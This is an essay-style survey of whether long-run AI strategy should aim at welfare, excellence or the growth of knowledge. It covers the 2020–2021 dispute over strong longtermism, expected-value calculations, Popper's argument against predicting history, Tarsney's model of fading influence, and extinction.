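# Knowledge growth or welfare as the aim of long-run AI strategy

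## Welfare, excellence and the growth of knowledge as standards

Long-run AI strategy is the study of what people should do now, while advanced artificial intelligence is still being developed, so that the centuries and millennia after it arrives go well. Much of the work concerns means, such as which risks to reduce, which institutions to build and how fast to move. But strategists also need a standard for judging whether the future goes well, and people who agree on nearly all the facts can still disagree about that standard. Some care only about the welfare of the future's inhabitants. Others think that knowledge, art and difficult achievement also matter for their own sake. A smaller group, drawing on the philosophy of science, would put the continued growth of knowledge first.

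These standards can give different answers about which of two futures is better. Suppose that civilisation can settle into either of two forms, each lasting a million years with the same number of people. In one, everybody is healthy, secure and content, and nobody minds that nothing new has been learned since the first few centuries. In the other, people keep discovering things, but this brings anxiety, failed projects and quarrels over what the discoveries mean, so people feel somewhat worse on average.

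### Welfarism and its theories of wellbeing

Welfarism is the view that a future is good only to the extent that the beings in it fare well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes wellbeing from other kinds of value by the notion of "good for". A Vermeer may be valuable for its serenity, which is not good for the painting but may be good for someone who looks at it. A welfarist counts the benefit to the viewer but not the serenity itself.

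Welfarists disagree about what is good for people. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. On Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is, so the contented civilisation is better by exactly the amount of extra pleasure it contains. The encyclopedia entry tests this view with a thought experiment in which a soul waiting to be born may choose eighty years of fulfilling human life, or the life of a barely sentient oyster that feels a faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If Bentham was right, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice, yet many people say they would refuse it at any length. John Stuart Mill avoided this conclusion by adding quality to duration and intensity. On his view, the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is by its nature worth more than any amount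 of animal pleasure. A hedonist of Mill's kind could favour the discoverers if the pleasures of discovery rank high enough. An old objection to Mill is that whatever makes those pleasures higher does not seem to be their pleasantness, in which case something other than pleasure is also good.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Part of the theory's appeal comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences they liked for the rest of their life. Someone who wants to write a great novel would not get what they want from the machine, because they would only hallucinate having written one. Desire theory seems to favour the contented civilisation, whose people want nothing they lack, unless it discounts desires formed in ignorance of the alternatives. The same entry describes an orphan,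 in training as a monk since early childhood, who turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either life. His choice is poor evidence that the monastery is best for him, and a people who stopped learning long ago are in much the same position. Some desire theorists therefore appeal to what a person would want if fully informed of the facts, but a civilisation without inquiry has little hope of finding out what its people would then want.

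Objective list theorists hold that wellbeing also includes goods such as knowledge and friendship, even when they bring no pleasure. They are still welfarists, because they count knowledge as making the knower's own life go better. So they can prefer the discovering civilisation if what its people learn adds more to their lives than the loss of comfort takes away. However, they seldom specify how much each good adds. Critics call the theory elitist, since it seems to count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Hybrid theorists answer by counting a good such as knowledge only when the person enjoys or wants it. On that view, discoveries would add nothing to the wellbeing of citizens who found them merely upsetting.

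### Perfectionism

Perfectionism here means the view that excellence is good in itself, even where it raises nobody's wellbeing. Philosophers use the word more loosely. Hurka's *Perfectionism* (2021) applies it to any theory of the human good built on objective goods such as knowledge, virtue and the achievement of difficult goals, and in a narrower sense only to theories that ground such goods in human nature. Much of this is compatible with objective list welfarism. Perfectionists in the sense used here differ from welfarists in believing that great achievements in art and science have value beyond any effect on human lives, a belief that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) includes under "nonhumanistic perfectionism".

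Suppose an automated observatory works out the whole history of the galaxy and stores the result where no conscious being will ever look. An objective list theorist sees no value in the archive, because it forms part of nobody's life. Some perfectionists might see value in it, but not all would. The twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross thought knowledge was good in itself, ranking it above pleasure and below virtue, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he also repeatedly claimed that only states of mind have value. So someone can think knowledge is good even when it doesn't benefit the knower, and still see no value in an archive that nobody will ever read.

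The two views also differ on who should know what. If knowledge matters as part of a good life, teaching a billion people some astronomy may do more good than one further discovery at the frontier. A perfectionist has more reason to care about the frontier. The encyclopedia's perfectionism entry quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that supporting the best a society can produce is just as important as spreading what is "merely good enough".

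To argue that excellence has value of its own, Ross compared two imaginary worlds with equal pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones, and asked which is better. We can apply the same test to knowledge. Hedonists can reasonably reply that virtuous people would normally make a world happier, so anyone who prefers their world may be responding to pleasure that the example rules out. The same objection applies to the choice between the two civilisations. A civilisation that keeps learning would be better at curing a new disease or deflecting an asteroid, and it is hard to ignore that advantage even when the example fixes everyone's comfort for the full million years. A preference for that civilisation is therefore only weak evidence for perfectionism.

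### The epistemic-growth view

The epistemic-growth view is that strategy should above all keep knowledge growing and errors correctable. Its defenders argue from how little people can foresee. Ben Chugg's *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* (2020) argues against strong longtermism, the claim that the best actions today are those with the best effects on the far future. Chugg points out that no moral code before the industrial revolution could have foreseen the need for an eight-hour working day, and that nobody a thousand years ago could have foreseen factory farming or climate change. Future problems will depend on solutions to present ones that nobody has found yet, so the best that people can do is to "safe-guard our ability to make progress and to correct our mistakes". This reasoning comes from the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, who told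 the journalist John Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that "All evils are due to lack of knowledge".

Someone who holds this view picks the discovering civilisation, even if they do not think discovery is good in itself. The contented civilisation may be badly wrong about something, such as the suffering of its animals, and it has no way to find out.

This way of thinking uses the terms exploration, stasis and lock-in. Exploration means trying ideas, ways of life or lines of research whose worth nobody yet knows. Mill defended it as "experiments in living". Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* revives his argument that people learn which lives are worth having by living them and comparing their experiences, so a theorist cannot work out the answer beforehand. Stasis is a lasting condition in which knowledge and institutions no longer improve. Lock-in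 occurs when some feature of civilisation, such as its values or rulers, becomes fixed for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the risks of lock-in, puts the duration at centuries, millennia or longer.

Lock-in can occur without stasis. A state might fix its constitution permanently while its physicists keep making discoveries. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature is locked in once there is far less uncertainty than before about how it will turn out in the long run, however much may change on the way.

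### Knowledge as a means, as an end, and as a process

Something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings about. Money is the usual example of a purely instrumental good. Knowledge can have both kinds of value, and much confusion comes from arguments that shift from one to the other. For example, the fact that vaccines save lives is no evidence that knowledge has final value. Hedonists deny that it does, and they can support vaccine research as strongly as anyone else because of the lives it saves.

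Philosophers often write "intrinsic" where "final" would be more accurate. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues for keeping the two words apart. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) explains that intrinsic value depends on a thing's internal properties, while final value is the value it has as an end. A proof has the same internal properties whether it is the first proof of a theorem or a rediscovery, because being new is a relation between the proof and what people already knew. Anyone who values the growth of knowledge for its own sake therefore values something relational, so "final" is the right word.

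The growth of knowledge also differs from its quantity. Suppose one society has 1,000 units of knowledge and learns nothing more, while another has 100 and adds five a year. The second catches up after 180 years and is ahead from then on. Over long periods, someone who cares only about how much a civilisation knows therefore has good reason to care about its rate of learning as a means.

The agreement ends if discovery has a limit. Forethought describes "technological maturity" as the point at which a society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. The stock of knowledge is then at its maximum and has stopped growing. Someone who values the stock would consider this a success, but someone who values growth as such would think the best part was over. A defender of the epistemic-growth view would ask how the society could be sure it had finished, and whether it could still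 notice a mistake.

By the time of his later book *Foundations of Ethics*, on the encyclopedia's reading, Ross had come to place the value in intellectual activity rather than in knowledge as such. On that view, people in a mature civilisation would lose original discovery but would still have something of value, because they could think hard about what their ancestors found. In the theory of wellbeing, some philosophers hold that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which starts well and gets worse, even if both contain the same total wellbeing. Whether the shape of a civilisation's history matters in the same way is an open question, and intuitions about single lives may not carry over to a civilisation that lasts a million years.

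### Expected value and the need for a measure

People can only choose actions that make one kind of civilisation more likely than another. The standard way to rank such actions is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Masrani (2020), who criticises how longtermists use the formula, writes it as a sum of terms p × u, where p is the probability of an outcome and u is its utility, or value.

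Take the two civilisations again. An "open" policy gives a 75 per cent chance of the discovering one and a 25 per cent chance of the contented one. A "settled" policy reverses the odds. A hedonist scores the contented civilisation at 100 and the discovering one at 80:

- open policy: 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 100 = 85
- settled policy: 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95

The settled policy wins. Now a perfectionist accepts every one of those figures but adds 50 for the discoveries themselves, which brings the discovering civilisation to 130:

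- open policy: 0.75 × 130 + 0.25 × 100 = 122.5
- settled policy: 0.25 × 130 + 0.75 × 100 = 107.5

The order has flipped, although the probabilities are the same. It flips as soon as the discoveries are worth more than 20, the value of the comfort given up for them, and forecasting can't establish whether they are. Masrani asks where the numbers come from. In engineering, people measure the probabilities from data and choose the utilities to suit a purpose, such as getting a robot across a room. For the far future, the utilities have to come from a moral view, so the formula can't rank anything until someone supplies one.

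Welfarists who agree about wellbeing can still rank populations differently. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *The Saturation View* that nearly every existing theory of how to value populations recommends a monoculture, in which the life that yields the most value per unit of resources is copied endlessly. The total view, which values a population by the sum of the wellbeing in it, directly implies this. MacAskill would prefer a vast and varied population, and proposes a measure on which further lives add less value the more they resemble lives that already exist. The Cosmos Institute thinks this addresses the wrong problem, because people will go on discovering what is worth wanting and any formula written today has to assume the answer. That objection counts against a formula that claims to be final, but anyone choosing between a policy that leaves the question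 open and one that settles it still relies on some ranking, written down or not.

### Three ways to privilege the growth of knowledge

"Strategy should privilege the growth of knowledge" can mean several things, and writers do not always signal which they intend.

Valuing the growth of knowledge above welfare can mean giving it absolute priority, so that no gain in welfare, however large, makes up for any loss of growth. In the example, a person who believed this would accept a policy that raised the chance of the discovering civilisation by one percentage point, even if it made everybody in both civilisations miserable. Derek Parfit considered a similar priority for "the best things in life" as a way to escape what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view's implication that some enormous population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent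 ones. Parfit also saw the difficulty. The encyclopedia's entry on perfectionism remarks that a Picasso may be better to look at than a Braque, but hardly infinitely better, and one could say the same of two theorems. Deutsch has suggested a related but more defensible idea. In a line reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he asks whether the imperative "not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" might be the only moral imperative. A society could obey this prohibition and still trade a good deal of research for comfort, as long as it kept its ability to change course.

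A milder claim is that growth deserves extra weight, like the 50 points in the example. Whether it outweighs welfare then depends on the amounts. With those scores, one more percentage point of probability for the discovering civilisation is worth 0.3 points, so a policy that gained it by taking ten points of wellbeing from everyone would be a bad one. This is easier to believe than absolute priority, but it gives up Parfit's escape, because enough mediocre lives can again outweigh the best things. It also doesn't settle how large the weight should be, and people who are unsure which moral view is right will be unsure about that too.

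The growth of knowledge can also serve as a working target, which a hedonist can adopt without giving up any part of hedonism. On this reading, nobody can know the 80 and the 100, so a strategist who cares only about welfare should stop estimating them and protect the things that let later people solve their own problems. Chugg's essay reads most naturally this way, although the "problem/knowledge focused ethics" that Chugg recommended in an online discussion could equally be a view on which knowledge has final value.

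Knowledge growth can serve as a working target only if it is dependably linked to welfare, and its defenders need to argue that it is. If we can't forecast distant welfare, we can't forecast how more knowledge will affect it either. Chugg answers that solutions do create new problems, but typically less severe ones. That is a generalisation from the past, and a few dangerous discoveries, such as an easily made weapon, could make it false. The Cosmos Institute also warns that a measure of wellbeing stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and counts of papers or theorems have the same problem.

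The following cases test each reading. Giving knowledge absolute priority is hard to defend wherever a little more discovery would cause a great deal of suffering. To support giving it extra weight, we need a case in which knowledge grows, nobody is better off as a result, and the future still seems improved. Treating it as a working target is hardest to defend where faster discovery might itself destroy the means of correcting mistakes.

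## The dispute over strong longtermism, 2020–2021

Chugg's defence of error correction began as a reply to a calculation in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill. They imagine Shivani, a philanthropist who has $10,000 and wants to do as much good as possible, whatever the cause. In their view, she can begin by ignoring all the effects her money would have in the next hundred or even thousand years, and choose based on the later ones.

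In late 2020 Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning, criticized the paper, and Chugg, who co-hosts a podcast with him, did the same in December. Many of the replies came from effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Everyone in the dispute wanted the future to go well, but they disagreed about whether anyone can aim directly at a good distant future.

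### From $10,000 to 100,000 lives

Greaves and MacAskill first estimate how many people are still to come. They give civilisation a 1 per cent chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, and assume ten billion people per century, roughly as at present. A billion years is 10⁷ centuries, so the expected number of future people is:

0.01 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁵, or one quadrillion

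They then suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 per cent (10⁻⁵). They count such a catastrophe as the loss of all those future lives, so the grants save 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10¹⁰ lives in expectation. Shivani's $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, so if every dollar does equal good, her share of the benefit is 100,000 lives.

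For comparison, they take the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bednets and saves a life for about $3,500. Shivani's money would save about three people there. The gap is so wide that large errors in the risk estimate leave the ranking unchanged:

| Cut in risk bought by $1 billion | Expected lives saved by $10,000 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 35,000 times as many |
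| 0.00001% | 1,000 | 350 times as many |
| 0.00000003% | about 3 | equal |

In the middle row, the grants are a hundred times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill suppose. Chugg makes the same adjustment and calls the result "more than twice as effective" as bednets, which is true but greatly understates the difference.

The calculation counts people who never come to exist as lives lost, which is consistent with the total view but not with many others. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add a case in which the population stays the same. Shivani gives a 1 per cent probability to a world government within a century. She thinks $1 billion spent on preventing great-power war and designing better institutions would raise wellbeing under that government by 0.1 per cent, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. Multiplying these figures gives the equivalent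 of 100 lives for her $10,000. This benefit depends on lock-in and is still 35 times that of bednets, compared with 35,000 times in the earlier calculation.

The revised paper, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, moves the main argument from Shivani to a whole society and uses three estimates of the number of future beings. The largest allows for settling other star systems and for conscious software, and the smallest allows for neither. These are their figures for the expected lives saved by each $100:

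| Spending | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, at $4,000 a life | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the most modest view of the future, in which humanity never leaves the Earth, asteroid detection and pandemic preparation are both less cost-effective than bednets, and only AI safety is more cost-effective. The case for strong longtermism then depends entirely on AI safety, the cause with the least data behind it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that nobody has hard quantitative evidence of its cost-effectiveness. They start from surveys of expert opinion and then pick numbers they regard as cautious.

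### Popper's argument against predicting history

Masrani's main weapon was an argument that Karl Popper published in *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957. "Historicism" was Popper's name for the belief that social science should predict the course of history by discovering its laws or trends. He had Marxism and fascism in mind, and dedicated the book to the victims of the belief in historical destiny. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, sets out his five steps, which run roughly as follows:

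1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can forecast events as physics forecasts the movements of the planets.
5. Therefore historicism aims at something impossible.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could write out the next century's physics today would already know it. Masrani (2020) gives the example of someone living in 1200, who could not have assigned even a low probability to the invention of the internet in the 1990s because they could not have conceived of it.

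Popper claimed that his argument ruled out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it, and he allowed that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked why longtermists could not make conditional predictions as well. Climate scientists make projections to 2100, and Daniel thought the dangers of AI were harder to predict than the climate but not different in kind.

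Masrani replies that climate science relies on laws, whereas longtermism relies on trends. The law of gravitation will still hold in 2061, when Halley's Comet returns. Trends such as population growth and the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip can stop at any time, and people who extended population trends in the 1970s predicted famines that never came.

This warning about extrapolation is fair, but it does not separate the two subjects as cleanly as Masrani needs. Scientists can use physical laws to predict how much the planet will warm for a given quantity of carbon dioxide, but how much people emit depends on what they invent, so Popper's argument applies to part of any warming forecast for 2100. Some longtermist claims, meanwhile, do not rely on extrapolation. Greaves and MacAskill expect a world government to last because governments have usually fallen to foreign rivals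 or to revolt, and neither would pose much threat to a world government with AI-controlled police and armies. They may be wrong, but they are predicting what would follow under stated conditions, which Popper permits. A trend can also be worth betting on without being a law. Masrani's own example of a nonsensical forecast, that artificial general intelligence would arrive within fifty years, looks more plausible now than when he wrote.

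### Probabilities without data

The critics also objected to the numbers. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and Chugg sees no way to settle a disagreement about one when there are no data. If one person thinks that AI safety work will cut existential risk by 5 per cent and another says 10⁻¹⁹ per cent, no observation can show who is closer. Even the second person's figure can lead to the longtermist conclusion, because a defender can always assume a larger number of future beings. Chugg notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has put the possible number as high as 10⁶⁴, and in the discussion offers a rival estimate of 10¹²⁴ + 3.

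Masrani went further and argued that expected values over the future do not exist. There are infinitely many possible futures, since somebody might shout "one", or "two", or any other number. These futures can be represented as an endless row of white and black balls, with black for those in which humanity dies out. If the colours alternate, half the balls seem to be black. If the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones follow each white one, two-thirds seem to be black. Without a rule for weighing parts of an infinite collection against each other, the probability of drawing a black ball has no meaning.

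A commenter on Masrani's *A case against strong longtermism* replied that the same reasoning would stop a host from estimating how many guests will come to a party next week, since infinitely many possible futures contain that party too. The host ignores almost everything about those futures except the number of guests. A longtermist can likewise ask whether any people will be alive in a thousand years. This reply succeeds, because whether anyone can answer that question well depends on the evidence and not on how many futures are possible.

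Masrani also proposed a more modest rule in the same discussion, that people should compare guesses only with other guesses and never with measured results. But a donor with a single budget must still choose between the two options, even without comparing them. The measurements also involve judgement. Another commenter pointed out that GiveWell, the organisation that evaluates the malaria charity, had made a fairly arbitrary adjustment for El Niño weather when estimating the benefits of treating children for worms. Chugg agreed that the difference between guesses and measurements was one of degree, and said that scepticism should grow with the number of assumptions.

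Greaves and MacAskill have "some sympathy" with the complaint about arbitrariness. They work out what a person would have to believe for spending on bednets to do more good than spending on AI safety. In one such set of beliefs, there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of catastrophe from AI is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that chance. Each $100 would then save 0.001 lives. They find this combination unreasonable, but concede that others will disagree. Their calculation at least shows which beliefs the dispute depends on, which Chugg's two unexplained credences do not.

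### Attention, and Deutsch's alternative

Chugg's second charge is that a society that takes the calculation seriously will neglect present problems and learn less. Chugg argues that attention is "zero-sum", so that an hour spent imagining the problems of the year 3000 is taken from present ones. People learn by trying solutions and seeing how they fail, and nobody now alive will get that feedback from an attempt to help people in the year 3000. If people had adopted longtermism a century ago, Chugg says, they would have neglected measles, HIV and factory farming, and would not have learned what they did from working on them.

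The critics take their alternative from Deutsch, whose 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* offers two maxims, "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble". The first means that no plan or institution will ever be free of error. The second means that anything the laws of physics allow can be achieved with the right knowledge. His prohibition on destroying the means of correcting mistakes follows from these maxims, because a society that expects to make mistakes and believes it can fix them should protect free criticism and its power to remove its rulers. Deutsch fears societies that suppress new ideas for the same reason.

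However, a soluble problem may still go unsolved. Smallpox was soluble in Deutsch's sense throughout the centuries when it killed people. His maxim does not guarantee that the knowledge will arrive before the disaster, and it does not help Shivani decide which problem to take first. The maxim also helps his opponents. When a commenter suggested that space settlement might prove practically impossible, Chugg replied that physics does not forbid it, so it was "just a problem to be solved". The commenter answered that anyone so confident should expect an enormous number of future people.

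The charge about attention weakened somewhat as the discussion went on. One commenter guessed that if everybody accepted longtermism, more than 90 per cent of attention would still go to things that already look like problems, because working on them is how people develop good judgement. Chugg was nearly ready to concede the point. Greaves and MacAskill ask where the next dollar should go while few people fund longtermist work. In the 2021 paper they say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's output already went to such work. In a later chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney discuss this gap between the minimal claim that the standard arguments support and a more expansive one, without deciding which is more plausible.

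By then the two sides agreed on much. Chugg accepted that nuclear war, pandemics and climate change were real problems that deserved work now. In a reply that is evidently his, Masrani limited the remaining disagreement to human extermination by AI, which he said was not a "current problem". That is a judgement about AI, and people who agree on the value of knowledge could still disagree about it.

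### The value of knowledge and the record of forecasters

One exchange did concern values. A commenter rejected Chugg's knowledge-focused ethics, saying that knowledge is worth having only "insofar as it promotes welfare". The commenter argued that if work on present problems produces knowledge that helps the distant future, longtermists already have reason to support it, and if it does not, losing that knowledge is no great loss. Asked whether knowledge creation had intrinsic value or was only useful, a respondent, evidently Masrani, answered "both" and added that supporting only research with foreseeable practical benefits would be impoverishing.

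The commenter's dilemma is sound within limits, but it assumes that people can know in advance how useful knowledge will be. If Popper's second step is right, they often can't. Nobody funding research knows what it will find, let alone how others will later use the results. So a person who cares only about welfare has a reason to pay for more inquiry than the visible benefits would justify, as a kind of insurance. This argument doesn't require knowledge to be valuable in itself, although it assumes that growth in knowledge helps more than it harms.

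Other commenters defended credences by pointing to forecasters' track records. Some people consistently predict better than others, so we can give their views more weight. Chugg preferred to judge the arguments directly. One commenter replied that nobody has time to judge every argument, and that most of us trust climate scientists without being able to check their work.

Good forecasting records justify less confidence than these commenters wanted. The commenter who raised them thought that direct checks become fairly meaningless at some level of probability, possibly as high as one in a thousand. The 0.001 per cent in Shivani's calculation is one in 100,000, and we would need hundreds of thousands of comparable forecasts to test whether events given that probability happen about that often. The philosopher Tarsney reviews the evidence in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* and finds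 that accuracy also falls as forecasts reach further ahead. In Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, accuracy fell towards the level of chance about five years out, but stayed above it. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. A good record is a reason to trust someone's forecasts for the next few years, which matters for AI policy, but it isn't enough to support the 0.001 per cent estimate.

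### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Tarsney asks how quickly our influence on the future would have to fade for Shivani's kind of calculation to fail. In his example, a foundation can spend $1 million either on public health in poor countries or on preventing human extinction. The public health spending would buy 10,000 years of healthy life, which he treats as one unit of value. For simplicity, he counts only the benefits of preventing extinction that arrive more than a thousand years from now.

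Those benefits may not last. Even if the grant saves civilisation, a later catastrophe might destroy it. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether the grant succeeded. Tarsney writes *r* for the expected number of such "nullifying" events per year. The probability that none has happened by year *t* is e^(−*rt*), so the expected benefit shrinks over time as if it were discounted at rate *r*.

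If humanity stays on Earth and its population remains steady, the expected value of the grant is:

*p* × *v* × (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

Here *p* is how much the grant raises the probability of surviving the next thousand years, *v* is the value of civilisation per year, and *T* is how long the Earth can support it. Tarsney sets *T* at 500 million years and *v* at 600,000 units, which represents six billion people living good lives. To estimate *p*, he assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point by devoting all its labour to that aim for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

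With those figures, the term in brackets is close to 1 unless *r* is extremely small, and the formula reduces to 0.000000012 / *r*. The grant therefore beats public health only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, which means less than one nullifying event per 80 million years or so. Tarsney calls this condition extremely demanding.

The case for longtermism is much stronger if people settle other stars. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the time spent travelling, so for a long time value grows faster than the discount reduces it. The grant then has the higher expected value if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event in roughly 7,400 years. Tarsney finds it plausible, but far from obvious, that the true rate is lower.

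He deliberately chose inputs unfavourable to longtermism, and the result depends heavily on *p*. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI, scaled down to $1 million, is 10⁻⁸, which is half a million times his figure. With that value in the Earth-bound formula, the grant is the better option as long as *r* is below about 0.006, or one nullifying event in about 170 years. A civilisation could easily be that stable. Much of the dispute about the distant future therefore depends on what a grant can achieve in the near future.

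Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about which version of the future is right. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a civilisation so stable that *r* is at most one in a million. Those two possibilities alone make the grant worth at least 47 units. Adding a remote chance of vast numbers of happy minds running on star-powered computers raises the figure to more than 100 billion. Tarsney's main result is that longtermism survives the challenge for someone who simply maximises expected value, but it may do so only because of tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Many people doubt that any decision should rest on such probabilities. One reviewer of the paper was willing to put the chance of the star-powered computers as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney thought overconfident.

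In Tarsney's model, the distant future can still matter even though our influence on it fades. Masrani would not accept the model, because it assigns precise probabilities from the start and because the value of *r* depends on weapons and defences that nobody has invented. Tarsney declines to estimate *r*, but suggests that it is below one in a hundred per year and sees no clear reason to rule out a value as low as one in 10²⁰.

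### Unknown discoveries and the risk of extinction

Our ignorance of future discoveries need not rule out assigning probabilities to extinction or lock-in. Although Popper showed that nobody can describe future knowledge in advance, we can describe the end of humanity without describing what causes it. Someone living in 1200 could not have thought of the internet, but they could have asked whether there would still be people in the year 2000, or whether one family would still rule France. They could have offered odds on either, because neither question mentions a discovery.

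The odds would still depend on discoveries. The danger from pandemics rises as viruses become easier to build and falls as vaccines become faster to make, and nobody knows how either will develop. Popper's second step is therefore a reason to distrust any narrow estimate. Greaves and MacAskill cite a study that used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic within a century, with results ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. That range is embarrassingly wide but still useful, because even the low end would justify some cheap precautions for the sake of people now alive.

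The critics also missed that Popper's argument applies to a world in which knowledge keeps growing, and knowledge stops growing under extinction or stasis. We can predict the state of an extinct civilisation in ten thousand years, even though we can't predict what an open one will be doing. Greaves and MacAskill build their case on what they call persistent states, conditions in which the world remains for an extremely long time once it has entered them. Popper's argument gives us little reason to doubt that extinction would persist, but strong reason to doubt any estimate of the value of the open future that extinction would prevent.

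Lock-in lies somewhere between the two. A regime that halted scientific research as well as constitutional change would be fairly predictable. If it let research continue, a discovery might bring it down, and its rulers could not know in advance what to forbid. Forecasts of lock-in are therefore more credible when they also include scientific stasis.

### Whether error correction escapes expected value

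The critics proposed protecting error correction as a way to act well without these calculations. Chugg pointed out that Andrew Wiles did not need a probability of success before working on Fermat's Last Theorem. A commenter asked why, in that case, anyone should spend money on preventing nuclear war instead of painting a wall blue. Chugg replied that nuclear weapons exist, that a state has used them, and that others have threatened to. These are good reasons because they show that nuclear war is not wildly improbable, which means Chugg was still comparing probabilities, though without writing them down.

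The same is true of Deutsch's prohibition. It clearly rules out an act that would certainly destroy the means of correcting mistakes, such as abolishing elections and the free press for good. But most decisions only shift the risk. For example, closing every laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might remove a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident that ends civilisation, but delay vaccines and so add a 0.2 per cent chance that some other outbreak does so. With those hypothetical numbers the laboratories should stay open, and if the numbers were swapped they should close. A rule against taking any risk with error correction would forbid both closing the laboratories and keeping them open.

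The critics are right about something important, though, because the laboratory example never required us to ask how many people will live in the future. Let *V* be the value of keeping the means of correction. The two policies differ by 0.1 per cent of *V*, so their ranking is the same whether *V* stands for ten billion people or 10⁴⁵. When every option affects the risk of the same loss, we can rank the options by comparing the risks, without the astronomical numbers. The comparison may be rough, but people can criticise it and revise it as they learn.

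The size of *V* matters again once we weigh error correction against another good, such as the lives that bednets save. People learned a great deal from the first bednet trials, but they learn almost nothing from the ten-millionth net, which may still save a child. Chugg and Masrani both want people to keep paying for that net, and the growth of knowledge can't be their main reason. Masrani quotes Popper's view that human misery is the most urgent problem of public policy, and that "no generation must be sacrificed" for an ideal of future happiness. By the same reasoning, it can hardly be right to sacrifice a generation for the knowledge its descendants would gain.

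This counts against giving the growth of knowledge absolute priority over welfare, a view that the critics' own examples contradict. The dispute did not settle the milder claim that knowledge deserves some extra weight for its own sake. Masrani asserted it and the commenter denied it, but neither described a case in which the answer would change what Shivani should do.

The growth of knowledge is easiest to defend as a working target, and in a narrower form than Chugg gave it. Where people can measure the effects of helping others, as with bednets, they should rely on the measurements. When effects are too distant to measure, it makes sense to ask which option leaves later people better able to find and correct mistakes, and to answer with rough probabilities instead of none. Tarsney's model suggests where such efforts would matter most. He expects reforms of institutions and values to have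 less lasting effects than preventing extinction, since later generations can undo a reform or arrive at it without our help. A new research council or a better voting system may therefore make little difference after a few centuries, while preventing an irreversible loss is more likely to matter for as long as civilisation lasts.

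## Extinction before science is finished

Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible loss. Greaves and MacAskill measure that loss by the future lives that would never be lived. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) argues that extinction would also be regrettable because it would leave important human projects, including science, incomplete.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) had already connected extinction with lost achievement. He asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the step from peace to the 99 per cent war is the bigger one. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was much bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

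Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the enormous sum of happiness that never comes about. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods", meaning the sciences, the arts and moral progress. For them, the highest achievements matter most, and those are still to come. Parfit expected the most progress in non-religious ethics, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

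The two groups agree only when the choice is between extinction and survival. Suppose the surviving 1 per cent build a pleasant farming society that lasts a billion years and never takes up science again. A classical utilitarian could think the survivors had saved nearly everything that mattered, while someone who cares about ideal goods would think most of it had been lost.

### What extinction would leave undone

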